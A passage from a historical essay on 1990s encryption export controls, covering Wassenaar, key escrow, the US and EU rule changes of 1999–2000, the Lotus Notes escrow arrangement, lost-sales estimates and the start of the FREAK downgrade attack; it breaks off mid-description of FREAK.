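Everything else that used encryption to keep data secret needed a license unless it qualified for a narrower exception, such as the one for cash machines. The note therefore did little to help a firm that designed and maintained encryption systems for individual customers. Some governments also read it narrowly. Switzerland required a license to send a program to a foreign company that planned to resell it, even if the resale would have been exempt. Dutch officials corrected exporters who interpreted the note too broadly.

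By September 1998, 27 of the 29 OECD countries controlled encryption exports, all but Iceland and Mexico. They differed mainly over the software note and over whether a download counted as an export:

| Country | Applied the software note to encryption? | Controlled downloads? | Restricted use at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes, like disks | No |
| Germany | Yes | No answer given | No |
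| United Kingdom | Yes | No | No |
| Finland | Yes | Yes | No |
| Switzerland | Yes | Yes | No |
| France | No | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | No | Unclear | No |
| New Zealand | No | No | No |
| United States | Only to mass-market software with keys up to 40 bits | Yes | No |

Two important free programs came from countries that did not exempt free software. Peter Gutmann released PGP 2.0 in New Zealand, where export law, at least in 1998, covered only physical goods such as disks. Eric Young published SSLeay from Australia, where the law was unclear about whether a download was an export. Programmers outside the US could thus publish either because the law deliberately exempted free software or because it was out of date.

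### Canada, Britain, France and Israel

Canada applied the software note in full, so a Canadian could publish encryption code for the whole world without a permit, which let OpenBSD ship strong encryption from Calgary. The exemption did not cover American code, because Canada controlled all goods of US origin. American encryption needed a Canadian permit to leave Canada even if it was in the public domain. The United States required no license for encryption going to Canada, so American code could enter Canada freely but could not lawfully leave without that permit. Canadian law therefore gave Canadian projects a reason to refuse American contributions.

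In October 1998 Canada's industry minister, John Manley, announced that Canadians could develop, import and use encryption of any strength, and that the government would not require key recovery. Products outside the exemption still needed permits, which officials routinely granted for encryption of up to 56 bits.

Britain also applied the note, and its controls covered only physical goods, so Apache-SSL, for instance, could be exported over the Internet without a license. For other products, the government would consider broad licenses at 56 bits, but it could ask the exporter to show that the product would work with "trusted third parties", licensed companies that would hold users' keys. The United States attached a similar condition to 56-bit exports in 1997 and 1998. British ministers consulted in 1997 on licensing such companies and had made the scheme voluntary by April 1998. A year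 later, the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* reported that the scheme seemed to have lost support. The center, a Washington group that campaigned against encryption controls, regarded Britain as the main supporter of American policy abroad.

France had by far the strictest rules of the large Western producers. It did not apply the software note, and it required authorization to import encryption from outside the European Union. A 1996 law let people freely use keys of up to 40 bits. People who used longer keys had to deposit copies with a licensed third party, which would give them to the authorities when the law required it.

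Prime Minister Lionel Jospin abandoned this system in January 1999. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the government feared that France would become isolated from its main partners, and it raised the limit for free use to 128 bits until parliament could change the law. Decrees followed on March 17. Producers, suppliers or importers still had to declare products between 40 and 128 bits before people could use them freely, according to an answer to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale. The government also planned criminal penalties for people who refused to give the courts a readable copy of encrypted documents, according to another published answer. France had been one of the few countries to support the United States on key escrow, and it dropped the policy before the United States did.

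Israel belonged to neither the OECD nor Wassenaar. The Electronic Privacy Information Center lists Israel, along with China and Russia, among ten states that restricted encryption at home, but adds that many of the ten did not seem to enforce their rules. Any controls Israel did enforce did not keep the Israeli company Check Point from leading the world market for firewalls. The 47 products Shehadeh counts from Israel, India and South Africa, all countries outside Wassenaar, made up 6% of the foreign products on the 1999 list. Shehadeh calls this 6% of the global encryption market, but the list did not record sales.

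American exporters' foreign rivals also faced controls, so the exporters were wrong if they implied otherwise. A Canadian or British firm, for example, also needed a government license to export a custom-built 128-bit system. The large differences were in boxed and free software, for which most allies required no license and the United States usually required one.

### The campaign for key recovery

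Customers who disliked key recovery could buy foreign products without it, so the Clinton administration needed other governments to adopt it too. In 1996 it asked the OECD to write guidelines on encryption policy. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a small group wrote the guidelines in one year instead of the usual two. The American delegation, led by the Justice Department, the FBI and the NSA, pressed for key escrow. France and Britain supported escrow, Japan's trade ministry strongly opposed it, and the Scandinavian governments thought it would undermine trust in encryption.

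The March 1997 guidelines were a nonbinding compromise. They gave users the right to choose any encryption method, "subject to applicable law". They said national policies "may allow" lawful access to readable text or keys, but must respect the other principles, including privacy, as far as possible. The Commerce Department's 1999 chapter *Encryption* described the guidelines as allowing for a worldwide system of key management. They did, but they also allowed governments to stay out of such a system.

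Clinton also appointed David Aaron, the former ambassador to the OECD, as special envoy for cryptography, and Aaron traveled to foreign capitals to promote key escrow. The department reported that he found most governments had concerns similar to Washington's. This was probably true, since police everywhere want to be able to read the data they seize, but sharing those concerns did not commit a government to American policy. In October 1997 the European Commission warned that restricting encryption could leave law-abiding people and companies unprotected against crime, and that key escrow would not completely stop criminals from using encryption.

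Some governments were waiting to see what others did. A Danish expert committee advised against regulation in June 1998 but suggested reconsidering if the general international approach moved toward it. Sweden's cabinet office expected in 1997 that several countries would introduce key deposits, and it wanted Swedish users to have Swedish deposit facilities. If a few large countries had adopted key recovery early, others might well have followed. But Belgium repealed its escrow law in December 1997, and France gave up its own in January 1999.

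### The Vienna decision of December 1998

On December 3, 1998, after two years of American effort, the Wassenaar members agreed in Vienna to rewrite the encryption rules. They freed products with keys of up to 56 bits, and replaced the mass-market half of the software note with a Cryptography Note that stopped at 64 bits. Public-key methods such as RSA, which need longer keys for the same strength, had a separate limit of 512 bits outside the mass-market note. EFA's *Wassenaar Arrangement 1998*, a page by the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, reproduces the text. Its effect on some typical products was roughly this:

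| Product | Wassenaar lists before | Wassenaar lists after |
|---|---|---|
| Custom-built 56-bit encryption system | Controlled | Free |
| Custom-built 128-bit encryption system | Controlled | Controlled |
| Mass-market hardware with 64-bit keys | Controlled | Free |
| Boxed 128-bit program sold in shops | Free | Controlled |
| Free 128-bit program that anyone may pass on | Free | Free |

"Controlled" meant that a government had to require permission for the export, but it could grant that permission freely. The 64-bit limit would lapse after two years unless every member agreed to renew it.

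The Americans and Germans described the result differently. Aaron said the agreement went a long way toward "leveling the playing field for exporters", and the Commerce Department said it had closed a significant loophole for mass-market software (USIS, *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision*, 1998). Five days after the meeting, the German economics ministry announced that the members had relaxed the controls and that "certain states" had failed to win special treatment for key-recovery products. Kuner, who translated the statement, took "certain states" to mean the United States (*German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar*, 1998).

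Each government accurately described the part it emphasized. Washington got the limit on boxed software it had wanted for years, and its allies gave up an exemption they had used since 1991. Germany kept key recovery out of the lists and preserved the exemption for free software. The German relaxation was less generous than it looked, because EFF had broken a 56-bit key five months earlier.

Critics at first feared that the agreement would be more restrictive than it was. In *German government press release on Wassenaar*, Möller (1998) translates a news report in which Hans-Christian Ströbele, a Green member of parliament, accused his own coalition government of giving in to American pressure. The GNU Project recalls in *The Wassenaar Arrangement* that it prepared for a ban on free encryption software. When the text appeared, the project concluded that the exemption still covered such programs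 and that the problem "seems to have been a false alarm".

### Why the gap stayed open

Canada quickly announced a way for exporters to exceed the 64-bit limit. On December 23, its Department of Foreign Affairs and International Trade published a notice, *Export Controls on Cryptographic Goods* (1998), saying that Canada would adopt the limit in its regulations. As soon as practicable, it would also issue a general permit for mass-market software with keys of up to 128 bits, so exporters would not have to apply one by one. Switzerland called its own changes "minor" and said they would not alter its liberal policy.

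A common 64-bit limit could have mattered a great deal to the NSA, because it covered the mass-market products that most worried the agency. But it would have worked only if every important producer applied it strictly, and Wassenaar could not make them do so. The American rules stayed tighter than the agreement, and Shehadeh notes that in 1999 the United States still limited mass-market encryption to 56 bits.

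Free software was harder to control. Each country that joins coordinated controls on machine tools reduces the supply, but a single lawful publisher of free software can supply everyone, so the country with the loosest rule determines what is available. Gerard Walsh, a former deputy head of Australia's security service, reached a similar conclusion in a 1996 review for the Australian government. He called the value of export controls "dubious" when most countries did not control imports and anyone could use the Internet. The government blacked out that passage, but an uncensored copy surfaced in January 1999.

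In a May 1999 letter to her German counterpart, Attorney General Janet Reno acknowledged that some Wassenaar members did not control Internet distribution of encryption, either because they exempted public-domain software or because their laws covered only physical goods. She wrote that this would make Wassenaar's controls "immaterial" unless governments dealt with it. Telepolis' *USA urges ban on encryption products over the Internet* prints the text of the letter. An adviser at the German economics ministry would not confirm that the letter existed, but he told Telepolis that regulating public-domain encryption would contradict German policy.

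The German cabinet set out that policy on June 2. Kuner (1999), in *Announcement of German Government Crypto Policy*, calls it the first position on which all the relevant ministries agreed, and says the economics and interior ministries had differed sharply until then. In *Key Elements of Germany's Encryption Policy* (1999), the German government promised not to restrict the availability of encryption in Germany and to encourage people to use it. It considered it "indispensable" that German companies be able to make strong encryption products, and wanted to help them compete abroad. It shared some of Reno's concern, saying that encryption must not undermine lawful surveillance and that ministries would report on the matter after two years. But misuse had so far caused no serious problems for German prosecutors.

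In November Germany went further when a federal ministry promised 318,000 marks, about $170,000, for GNU Privacy Guard (GnuPG), a free encryption program that did the same job as PGP (Wayner, 1999, *Germany Awards Grant for Encryption*). Werner Koch, the project's leader in Düsseldorf, planned an easy-to-use Windows version that would work with Microsoft Outlook. He also wanted a version for Lotus Notes, because US law let Lotus export only weakened encryption. The grant was small, but it was meant to address the main weakness of foreign encryption products, which was that few people used them.

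Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary, told Wayner that source code was more dangerous than finished software because people could modify it easily. He compared it to machine tools, which governments control more strictly than the goods they make. By that reasoning, the Vienna agreement was backward, since it tightened the rules for boxed programs and left published source code uncontrolled. The Bureau of Export Administration nevertheless told Congress in 2000 that the Wassenaar agreements reflected the American position.

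### The European regulation of 2000

Export controls obstructed the European Union's single market, which gave the Union its own reason to loosen them. Its 1994 regulation required a license to export many encryption products from the Union and, for a transitional period, to send some of them between member states. A French supplier could need official permission to sell to a bank in Belgium. In 1998 the European Commission proposed that sellers should only have to notify the authorities of shipments within the Union.

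In June 2000 the member states adopted Council Regulation 1334/2000, which went further by freeing most encryption trade within the Union and creating a general authorization for exports to ten close partners, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Switzerland. A German company could now sell most 128-bit products to customers in Paris or Tokyo without applying for an individual license. American companies selling to the same customers would have been at a disadvantage, and in October the United States loosened its own rules for the EU and eight other countries.

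The regulation also met part of Reno's request. It covered software sent electronically outside the Union, so British companies could no longer avoid a license by offering a controlled product as a download. But it kept the exemption for public domain software, so Koch could go on publishing GnuPG for anyone in the world to copy. Wassenaar later removed the 64-bit limit on mass-market products, and BIS amended the American rules to match.

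## Why did the administration lift most of the controls in 1999 and 2000?

By the time the European Union adopted its regulation in June 2000, the United States had lifted most of its encryption controls. Officials at the time mainly cited the growth of electronic commerce, competition from foreign products and the Defense Department's dependence on commercial software. The evidence for other common explanations, such as the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Bernstein or Al Gore's run for president, is mostly that these events happened around the same time.

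### The rules from 1996 to 2000

The table shows what companies could export without applying for a license for each sale.

| Step | What could go, and to whom | Condition | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of December 30, 1996 | 56-bit products until the end of 1998; key-recovery products of any key length | One-time review; for 56-bit products, also a key-recovery plan | Most other products above 40 bits; source code in electronic form |
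| Rule of December 31, 1998 | 56-bit products to any buyer; any key length to US firms' subsidiaries, and to banks, health organizations and online merchants in 46 countries | One-time review of most products | Stronger products for most other buyers |
| Announcement of September 16, 1999 | Promised any key length for private buyers, and retail products for governments too | Review before sale, reports afterward | Everything as before, until the new rule |
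| Rule of January 14, 2000 | As promised, plus published source code | Review before sale, reports on some exports; only a notice for published source code | Non-retail products for governments |
| Rule of October 19, 2000 | Nearly all products to any buyer in 23 countries, including governments | A review request, but no wait for the answer | Code-breaking tools; non-retail products for other governments |

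Canada needed no license under any of these rules. Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria stayed off limits throughout.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) required a company that wanted to export a 56-bit DES product to file a business plan with milestones for making or selling key-recovery products. Permission lasted six months at a time, and the bureau renewed it only if the company kept to the plan. From 1999 the company could have sold further copies only to existing customers, under a license, and in proportion to what they already had.

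The administration abandoned these terms before they ran out. In September 1998 the White House eliminated the key-recovery plans and announced exemptions by industry (*Administration Updates Encryption Policy*, 1998). Under the rule that followed, a hospital in one of the 46 countries could buy 128-bit American software, but a furniture maker in the same country usually could not. The main exception was for "recoverable" products, such as firewalls that let a company's network administrator access the readable text. Exporters could sell those to businesses in many countries under a standing license.

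The September 1999 announcement took four months to become a rule. Officials had aimed for December 15. They circulated a first draft on November 19, and companies and privacy groups criticized it. In December the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised Draft of the BXA's Proposed Encryption Regulations* (2000) substantially changed the terms for source code and retail products, and most of those changes remained in the final rule.

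### Retail products

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) defined a retail product by how people bought and used it, whatever its key length. The product had to be generally available, for example in shops or in large volume by mail order or over the Internet. Its encryption had to be hard for users to change, and it could not need substantial supplier support or be customized for a buyer. Free downloads could qualify, but high-end routers and other equipment for large networks could not.

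An American firm could sell a foreign tax office a browser with 128-bit encryption without a license, but it needed one to sell the office a custom-built system. The distinction mattered less for private customers, because a company could ship them any reviewed product. If the bureau had not objected within 30 days of receiving a complete request, the company could ship without waiting for an answer.

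The retail category was broad. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies asked for reviews of 1,077 items with keys above 64 bits between January 14 and the end of September 2000, and the bureau classed 65% of them as retail.

Sales to governments would still need licenses. When a reporter asked why at the September 1999 press conference, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre replied, "Because we insisted on it." *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) called the rule a clever compromise between business and the intelligence agencies. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Susan Landau both worked at Sun Microsystems, which wanted looser rules. They pointed out that the rule kept control of products that protect national communication systems, the main target of American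 interception.

### Published source code, before and after

Suppose a programmer in Boston had written a free email program with 128-bit encryption in 1999 and wanted to post the source code on her web site. Posting it counted as an export unless she took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. She could have applied for a license, but Hecker writes that the bureau would grant one only in very special circumstances.

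None of the license exceptions helped her either. Hecker explains that they required a short key or a working key-recovery feature, and anyone with the source code could change the key length or remove the feature. In practice, she could either keep the code in North America or print it as a book.

From January 14, 2000, she could do the following:

1. She emailed the web address of the code to the bureau, with a copy to an address at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. The bureau estimated that a notice would take five minutes.
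2. She posted the code the same day, without a review and without checking who downloaded it. She still could not knowingly send it to the seven barred countries, but posting it for anyone to download did not count as knowing.
3. She could then help foreign programmers work on the code. They could build products from it without an American review.

The rule was almost as lenient if the programmer charged royalties on commercial products made with her code. She still only had to send a notice, but some foreign products built on the code had to be reported. Diffie and Landau thought that even the notice requirement might be an unconstitutional prior restraint. They also saw little use in it, since the intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway.

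### Electronic commerce and the Defense Department

The September 1999 announcement came exactly a year after Gore announced the 1998 changes. According to the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999), the administration had committed in 1998 to a review within a year. That commitment is enough to explain the announcement's timing, but not its content.

Four senior officials, including the defense secretary and the attorney general, explained the policy in a report to Clinton, *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999). They wrote that it had become harder to balance the competing interests by limiting exports, citing the need for strong encryption in electronic commerce, increasingly sophisticated foreign products, a growing number of vendors and new ways of distributing software.

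Electronic commerce was already shaping the rules well before the Ninth Circuit ruled or SAFE gathered a House majority in 1999. In 1997 and 1998, the administration had exempted banks, then health organizations and online merchants, all of which handled sensitive data or payments.

The Defense Department had its own reason to want strong commercial encryption. Cohen and colleagues reported that the department had 2.1 million computers on networks on an average work day, and that 95% of its communications went over public circuits or used commercial hardware or software. If export rules led manufacturers to build weak products, the department had to buy those or pay for custom ones. Diffie and Landau thought custom products were so uneconomical that the government could get what it needed only by loosening the controls.

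In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Hamre told reporters that the Defense Department had written the first draft of the strategy. He was answering a news report that the White House had sacrificed national security to please the high-tech industry, so he had an obvious motive to stress his department's role. But Diffie and Landau, who were on the other side of the dispute, also believed that the department's needs had helped change the policy.

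The department's needs do not explain why officials stopped fighting strong encryption in mass-market products. Cohen had told Congress in 1997 that such encryption was the main threat, yet the new policy removed almost all controls on it. When a reporter asked what had changed, Hamre answered that the bills in Congress would have eliminated technical reviews and sales reports, which the new policy kept. That explains why he preferred the policy to the bills, but reviews and reports do not enable the NSA to read encrypted messages.

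Diffie and Landau's partial explanation is that the intelligence agencies had less reason to keep fighting for the policy. Officials had defended the controls in public by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and pedophiles, and their proposals had come to suit the police, who could use recovered keys in individual cases with a court order. Key recovery did little for the NSA, which wanted to search foreign traffic in bulk. This explanation is plausible, but Diffie and Landau cite no official who gave it.

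### Foreign competition and lost sales

Officials acknowledged foreign competition but did not concede that it made the controls futile. Cohen and colleagues wrote that American companies "believe their markets are increasingly threatened by foreign manufacturers", but gave no sales figures. Early in 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration told Congress that the new policy responded to "international marketplace developments". But in the same chapter of its report, the Bureau said that only a few countries could make highly sophisticated encryption, so controls could still be very effective.

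In fiscal year 1999 the bureau approved 1,517 license applications, worth about $3.7 billion, and denied 20, worth about $13 million. The denials understate by an unknown amount how much business the companies lost, because a company that expected a refusal had little reason to apply, or even to develop the product.

Participants' recollections suggest that the companies' argument mattered even though nobody had tested it carefully. Jarvis and Martin interviewed some of the participants in 2021. In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, they concluded that the decisive factor in the government's decision to give up key escrow was industry's claim that escrow would hold back its growth abroad. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told them that "nobody looked too closely" at the claim. He thought the industry might have found a way to sell escrow abroad, but said nobody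 relied on the NSA for market studies.

Jim Bidzos of RSA recalled meeting Clinton at a fundraising event in late 1997. According to Bidzos, Clinton said that Bidzos had the better argument, but that the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI were all urging caution. Bidzos was an interested party recalling a conversation more than twenty years later, but his account describes an administration already weighing economic growth against its security agencies' advice two years before it changed course.

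Jarvis and Martin got only about a dozen of the 55 interviews they requested, and they studied key escrow rather than export controls as a whole. But the two policies were closely linked until the end of 1998, because the export rules rewarded companies for working on key recovery. New America's *Doomed to Repeat History?* also credits pressure from industry, along with public interest groups, for ending that link.

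In one of the interviews, Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's interagency committee on encryption, said PGP was "background noise" in policy discussions. He thought commercial products were a much greater threat to intelligence gathering. Free foreign software had shown that the controls did not fully contain strong encryption, but the prospect of American companies losing customers had much more influence on policy.

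Allied governments' refusal to adopt key recovery weakened the administration's case in a similar way. Two of Jarvis and Martin's interviewees said the OECD's 1997 guidelines, which did not endorse key escrow, had been particularly influential in Washington. France's reversal in January 1999 came too late to explain why the United States dropped its key-recovery plans in September 1998. It could have influenced the September 1999 decision, but the officials who announced that decision did not mention it.

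### The bills in Congress

The SAFE bill had enough backers to pass the House in 1999 but not enough to override a veto. The day after the administration announced its policy change, *Wired* reporter Declan McCullagh doubted that the bill could explain the decision. He pointed out in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* (1999) that senators could easily have filibustered the bill and that Clinton had threatened to veto it.

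The administration still had reason to avoid that fight. A veto would have set Clinton against a House majority and much of the software industry, and a new law would have been harder to adjust than a regulation. Diffie and Landau thought the administration gave in to keep control that a new law would have taken away. According to Route Fifty (1999), Clinton also saw a political advantage in helping companies while heading off legislation.

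The press conference supports part of this account. Steinberg presented the new policy as a more balanced alternative to the bills. Hamre said he had asked two House committee chairmen to protect his department from legislation, and that both supported the new approach. Officials were using the policy to oppose the SAFE bill, but this does not prove that they would have kept the controls without the bill.

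Hamre overstated the difference between the new policy and SAFE when he said the bill stripped away any meaningful technical review. The 1999 version of the bill included a review of up to 15 days, while the January rule gave the bureau 30 days and let it ask for more information.

### New money for police and intelligence

On the day of the announcement, Clinton sent Congress the Cyberspace Electronic Security Act. He said the bill would authorize money for a Technical Support Center at the FBI to help police across the country deal with encrypted evidence (Clinton, 1999, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). Attorney General Janet Reno told reporters that industry had suggested the center in talks a year earlier. She admitted that more criminals and terrorists would use encryption under the new policy, but thought police could cope with the center's help.

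Hamre said the intelligence agencies would need a "fairly significant research and development program" and that he could not discuss some parts of the budget. The promise of money probably made it easier for the agencies to agree, and officials said openly that the new tools were part of the package.

McCullagh noticed that the bill would also have let prosecutors use decrypted evidence without revealing how they had obtained it. He suggested that this might explain why the police and intelligence agencies had given way. There is only weak support for the idea that the agencies could already break strong encryption. Reno would not say how she expected to get the decrypted evidence, and Hamre said that the agencies still had to develop new tools.

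The police did not get new legal powers in exchange for looser exports. The administration had already removed from its bill a proposal for searches without immediate notice to the suspect, and Reno said the bill gave police no new authority to obtain evidence. Hamre called the law-enforcement part of the strategy essential, but Commerce issued the export rule in January 2000 without waiting for Congress to act on the bill. A year later, the Congressional Research Service still described the bill as a proposal.

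### Bernstein, DES and the election

The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein four months before the announcement. Diffie and Landau list the case among the pressures on the government, and the new rule allowed the kind of publication Bernstein had sued over. But none of the officials at the press conference mentioned the case, and neither did Cohen and colleagues in their report.

The later drafts suggest that open-source development was another reason for freeing source code. The bureau substantially changed the source code section after public comments, and said in January that the new version was meant "in part" to take account of such development. The lawsuit could also have been a reason, though an unstated one. The ruling may have helped free source code, but it is a poor explanation for letting companies export finished products, which it did not cover.

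Participants also disagreed about how much the earlier court rulings mattered. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, told Jarvis and Martin that the rulings were the main reason key escrow ended. McConnell said that the policy papers sent to the President never mentioned the cases as material to the discussion. McConnell is probably the better witness on this point because he worked on the policy, and Steinberg named him as one of the two staff members who had made the September 1999 strategy possible.

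The breaking of DES is also consistent with the timing, since EFF's key search succeeded two months before the administration freed 56-bit exports. By then customers wanted 128-bit encryption, and Diffie and Landau called the concession "too little, too late". The 1999 report mentions DES only to praise its contribution to electronic commerce.

Cohen and colleagues expected AES, the planned replacement for DES, to become just as common. AES would use keys of at least 128 bits, so a 64-bit limit would have kept companies from freely exporting products that used the government's new standard. This was a good reason to drop the limit, though Cohen and colleagues did not give it.

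The election is the explanation with the least evidence. Diffie and Landau say that Gore's campaign saw Silicon Valley's support as crucial, but they cite no source. McCullagh noted that Gore happened to be in Silicon Valley around the time of the announcement, but also that technology executives cared more about Internet taxes and liability for the year 2000 computer bug. Reno could remember about two meetings with Gore on the policy. His advisers very likely considered the election, but nothing in the public record shows that it changed the decision.

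### Matching Europe in 2000

The October 2000 rule has the best-documented cause, which was the European Union's decision to free encryption exports to its members and close partners. Companies were already worried about this when the bureau issued the January rule, and the bureau promised to make sure American exporters were not at a disadvantage if it happened. The European Union acted in June, and on July 17 the White House's *Assuring Security and Trust in Cyberspace* (2000) announced a further update to the export controls.

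In October the Commerce Department's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) said that the new rule made American policy comparable to Europe's. The rule ended the 30-day wait for the 23 countries and let companies sell products there with sockets for outside encryption, which the January rule had still restricted.

This was the clearest case in which foreign competition changed the American rules. European exporters were about to gain a legal advantage over American ones, and the administration removed that advantage within four months. The case did not depend on a survey of foreign products or their quality.

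## What did the controls achieve while they lasted, and at what cost?

The controls seem to have had more effect on people who used whatever encryption came with their browser or operating system than on people who went looking for it. Outside the United States, the built-in encryption was usually weak or absent until 2000. Foreigners who sought out strong encryption could get it throughout the 1990s, and the government eventually gave up the controls, which is why they are usually judged a failure.

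### The case that they bought time

The most careful assessment of the period is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress had ordered. Of the 16 committee members who wrote it, 13 had security clearances. The committee understood the controls as an attempt to buy time. Senior intelligence officials already accepted that they would lose some access to foreign communications in the long run, so a good encryption program on a Finnish server did not prove that the policy had failed.

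The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption because American firms made more than half of the world's information technology sales, the controls limited the encryption those firms could export, and very few foreign firms sold general-purpose products with encryption built in. Customers abroad could buy separate security programs, but people use these less because they are less convenient. The committee likewise thought that two copies of Zimmermann's PGP abroad were no threat to national security, but that 20 million might be.

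Lotus wanted the export controls lifted but considered them a success by one important measure, that "no mass-deployed worldwide cryptography has emerged" (Kaufman, *Differential Workfactor Cryptography*, 1996).

Americans could legally use any encryption they liked, but they did not use much of it either. Denning cites a survey in which 17% of US companies used encryption for confidentiality in 1995, and another from 1996 in which 6% of security managers reported using public-key encryption. The committee could not separate the effect of the controls from lack of interest. The American figures are an imperfect comparison, though, because the controls also affected what Americans could buy. The FBI told the committee that, because of the controls, encryption products had probably reached the American market more slowly and in smaller numbers.

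Key length may have mattered less than whether a product encrypted anything at all. Much general intelligence gathering at the time relied on sifting large volumes of unencrypted traffic for interesting messages. The National Research Council warned that this would become vastly harder if most of that traffic were encrypted, even with 40-bit keys. An agency that takes ten minutes to break one 40-bit message can't break millions of them to find the ones worth reading.

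The NSA therefore gained most when companies left encryption out, as some did. One company told the committee that it had removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including the password and identity checks that the rules exempted. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for verifying users on a network, stripped out its encryption code and every instruction that called it.

The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually but not eliminating them. Under its plan, companies could easily export 56-bit DES, and the limit would rise as computers improved. Approved foreign firms could get stronger products if they agreed to hand over readable text on a lawful request. Keeping some controls would "buy time" for the security agencies to adjust. The committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, but EFF broke it two years later, so even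 a gradual relaxation would have had to be faster than the committee assumed.

### Weaker products at home

According to the National Research Council, writing a second version of a product was a relatively small part of the cost of keeping separate versions for home and abroad. Most of the expense came from marketing, manufacturing and supporting both, especially for software that ran on many kinds of computer. Large vendors tended to settle for one version that would pass export review.

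Even when a strong version existed, many Americans ended up with the weak one. Foreigners could download anything Netscape put online, so it offered the exportable browser as a download and sold the strong one in boxes. The download was more convenient, and far more Americans used it. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module, but the committee expected that many wouldn't.

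American companies were also exposed abroad. Intruders at one multinational's support office in China apparently copied its paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made that harder because a Chinese company owned the site.

### The Lotus Notes arrangement

Lotus Notes, a program for email and shared documents, came in a North American edition and a weaker international one. In January 1996 IBM, which owned Lotus, got permission to export 64-bit keys in return for giving the US government a head start on each of them. Kaufman describes the method:

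1. Notes chose a random 64-bit key to encrypt the data.
2. The international edition took 24 of those bits, encrypted them under a public key that the US government had supplied, and attached the result to the data.
3. An eavesdropper faced 2^64 possible keys. The government could recover the 24 bits with its private key, which left 2^40 possibilities, about 16.8 million times fewer.
4. The recipient's copy of Notes, which knew the full key, repeated the second step and compared the results. If the attachment was missing or wrong, it refused to decrypt the data. To get rid of the attachment, users would have had to alter the software at both ends.

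Notes mixed random padding into the 24 bits before encrypting them, and the recipient needed the same padding to repeat the calculation. The padding had to be sent encrypted, because an eavesdropper who learned it could have encrypted each of the 2^24 possible values until one matched the attachment, and then searched the remaining 2^40 keys just as the government could.

At the speed of Doligez's 1995 search, trying every 40-bit key would take 15 days, and trying every 64-bit key would take nearly 700,000 years. Foreign Lotus Notes customers were therefore much better protected than before against everyone except the US government. IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996) quotes the developer Ray Ozzie: "We were desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution".

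Some customers had not understood the arrangement. Nearly two years later, Laurin and Froste (1997), in *Secret Swedish E-Mail Can Be Read by the U.S.A*, reported that Notes users in Sweden included 349 members of parliament and 15,000 employees of the tax agency. They wrote that most of the country's 400,000 to 500,000 users believed Notes was more secure than it was. Lotus had described the scheme publicly, so it was not a secret back door, but it gave foreign competitors a real example to use against American software.

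### How much did American firms lose?

The National Research Council collected the main estimates of lost sales and added a minimum of its own:

| Source of the estimate | Amount | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association survey, cited by the Software Publishers Association | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | $6–9 billion | Revenue "at risk" because firms could not sell DES-strength products worldwide |
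| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $3–6 billion a year by 2000 | Potential sales of encryption products |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $30–60 billion a year by 2000 | Potential sales of the computer systems that went with them |
| National Research Council, 1996 | At least a few hundred million dollars a year | The market that the controls affected |

The industry groups wanted looser rules, and their largest figures are upper limits. They include the full value of any computer system whose buyer might want encryption in it. A buyer who needed encryption might reject the whole system, but nobody knew how many would. The committee's minimum is the annual value of products sold specifically for security, so it also measures the size of a market rather than losses. Denning quotes this minimum as "a few million dollars", which is evidently a slip. The committee could not determine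 the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100.

Better surveys would not have settled how many sales the controls prevented, because a lost sale is hard to define. An American firm might not have bid because it expected to be denied an export license, or a foreign customer might never have invited it to bid. A customer who bought a German product might have chosen it for its encryption, its price or its salesman. Some cases were clearer. The Software Publishers Association told the committee about a company that lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES-based encryption to a foreign firm. Such cases show that some firms suffered badly, but they can't be added up into a national total.

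Companies worried more about the sales they would lose later. Once a business has built its work around a program, it seldom switches, so a foreign firm that sold to it first might keep the customer for years. Altman and McGlone report that critics said the Commerce and NSA study, released in January 1996, neglected this advantage. Brokat, the German banking-software firm, is the best example. By September 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European Internet banking market, according to the advisory panel's report in Hoffman and colleagues.

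Foreign competitors could also hurt the NSA, because American exporters had to show the government how their products worked, sometimes including the source code, and the National Research Council noted that foreign firms were much less likely to do so. American firms were also investing abroad. RSA Data Security, for instance, announced a partnership to fund Chinese government scientists to develop encryption software that might be stronger than what RSA could easily export.

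The broad loss of American leadership that the industry predicted had not happened by 2016, when the most widely used encryption products were still American.

### FREAK and Logjam

One harm from the controls appeared fifteen years after they ended. To qualify for easy export, a product with 40-bit keys also had to limit the public key it used to set up a connection, generally to 512 bits. SSL therefore included export-grade options, and early versions of its successor, TLS, kept them. In 2015 many servers still accepted these options, although modern browsers no longer requested them. Researchers found two ways an attacker could bring them back into use.

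The first, called FREAK, became public in March 2015. Its discoverers included researchers at INRIA, the French institute where Doligez had found his 40-bit key twenty years earlier. It worked like this:

1. The browser asked the server for ordinary RSA encryption.
2. An attacker between the two, for example on a Wi-Fi network, changed the request to export-grade RSA.
3. The server replied with a 512-bit public key, signed with its normal, longer key.
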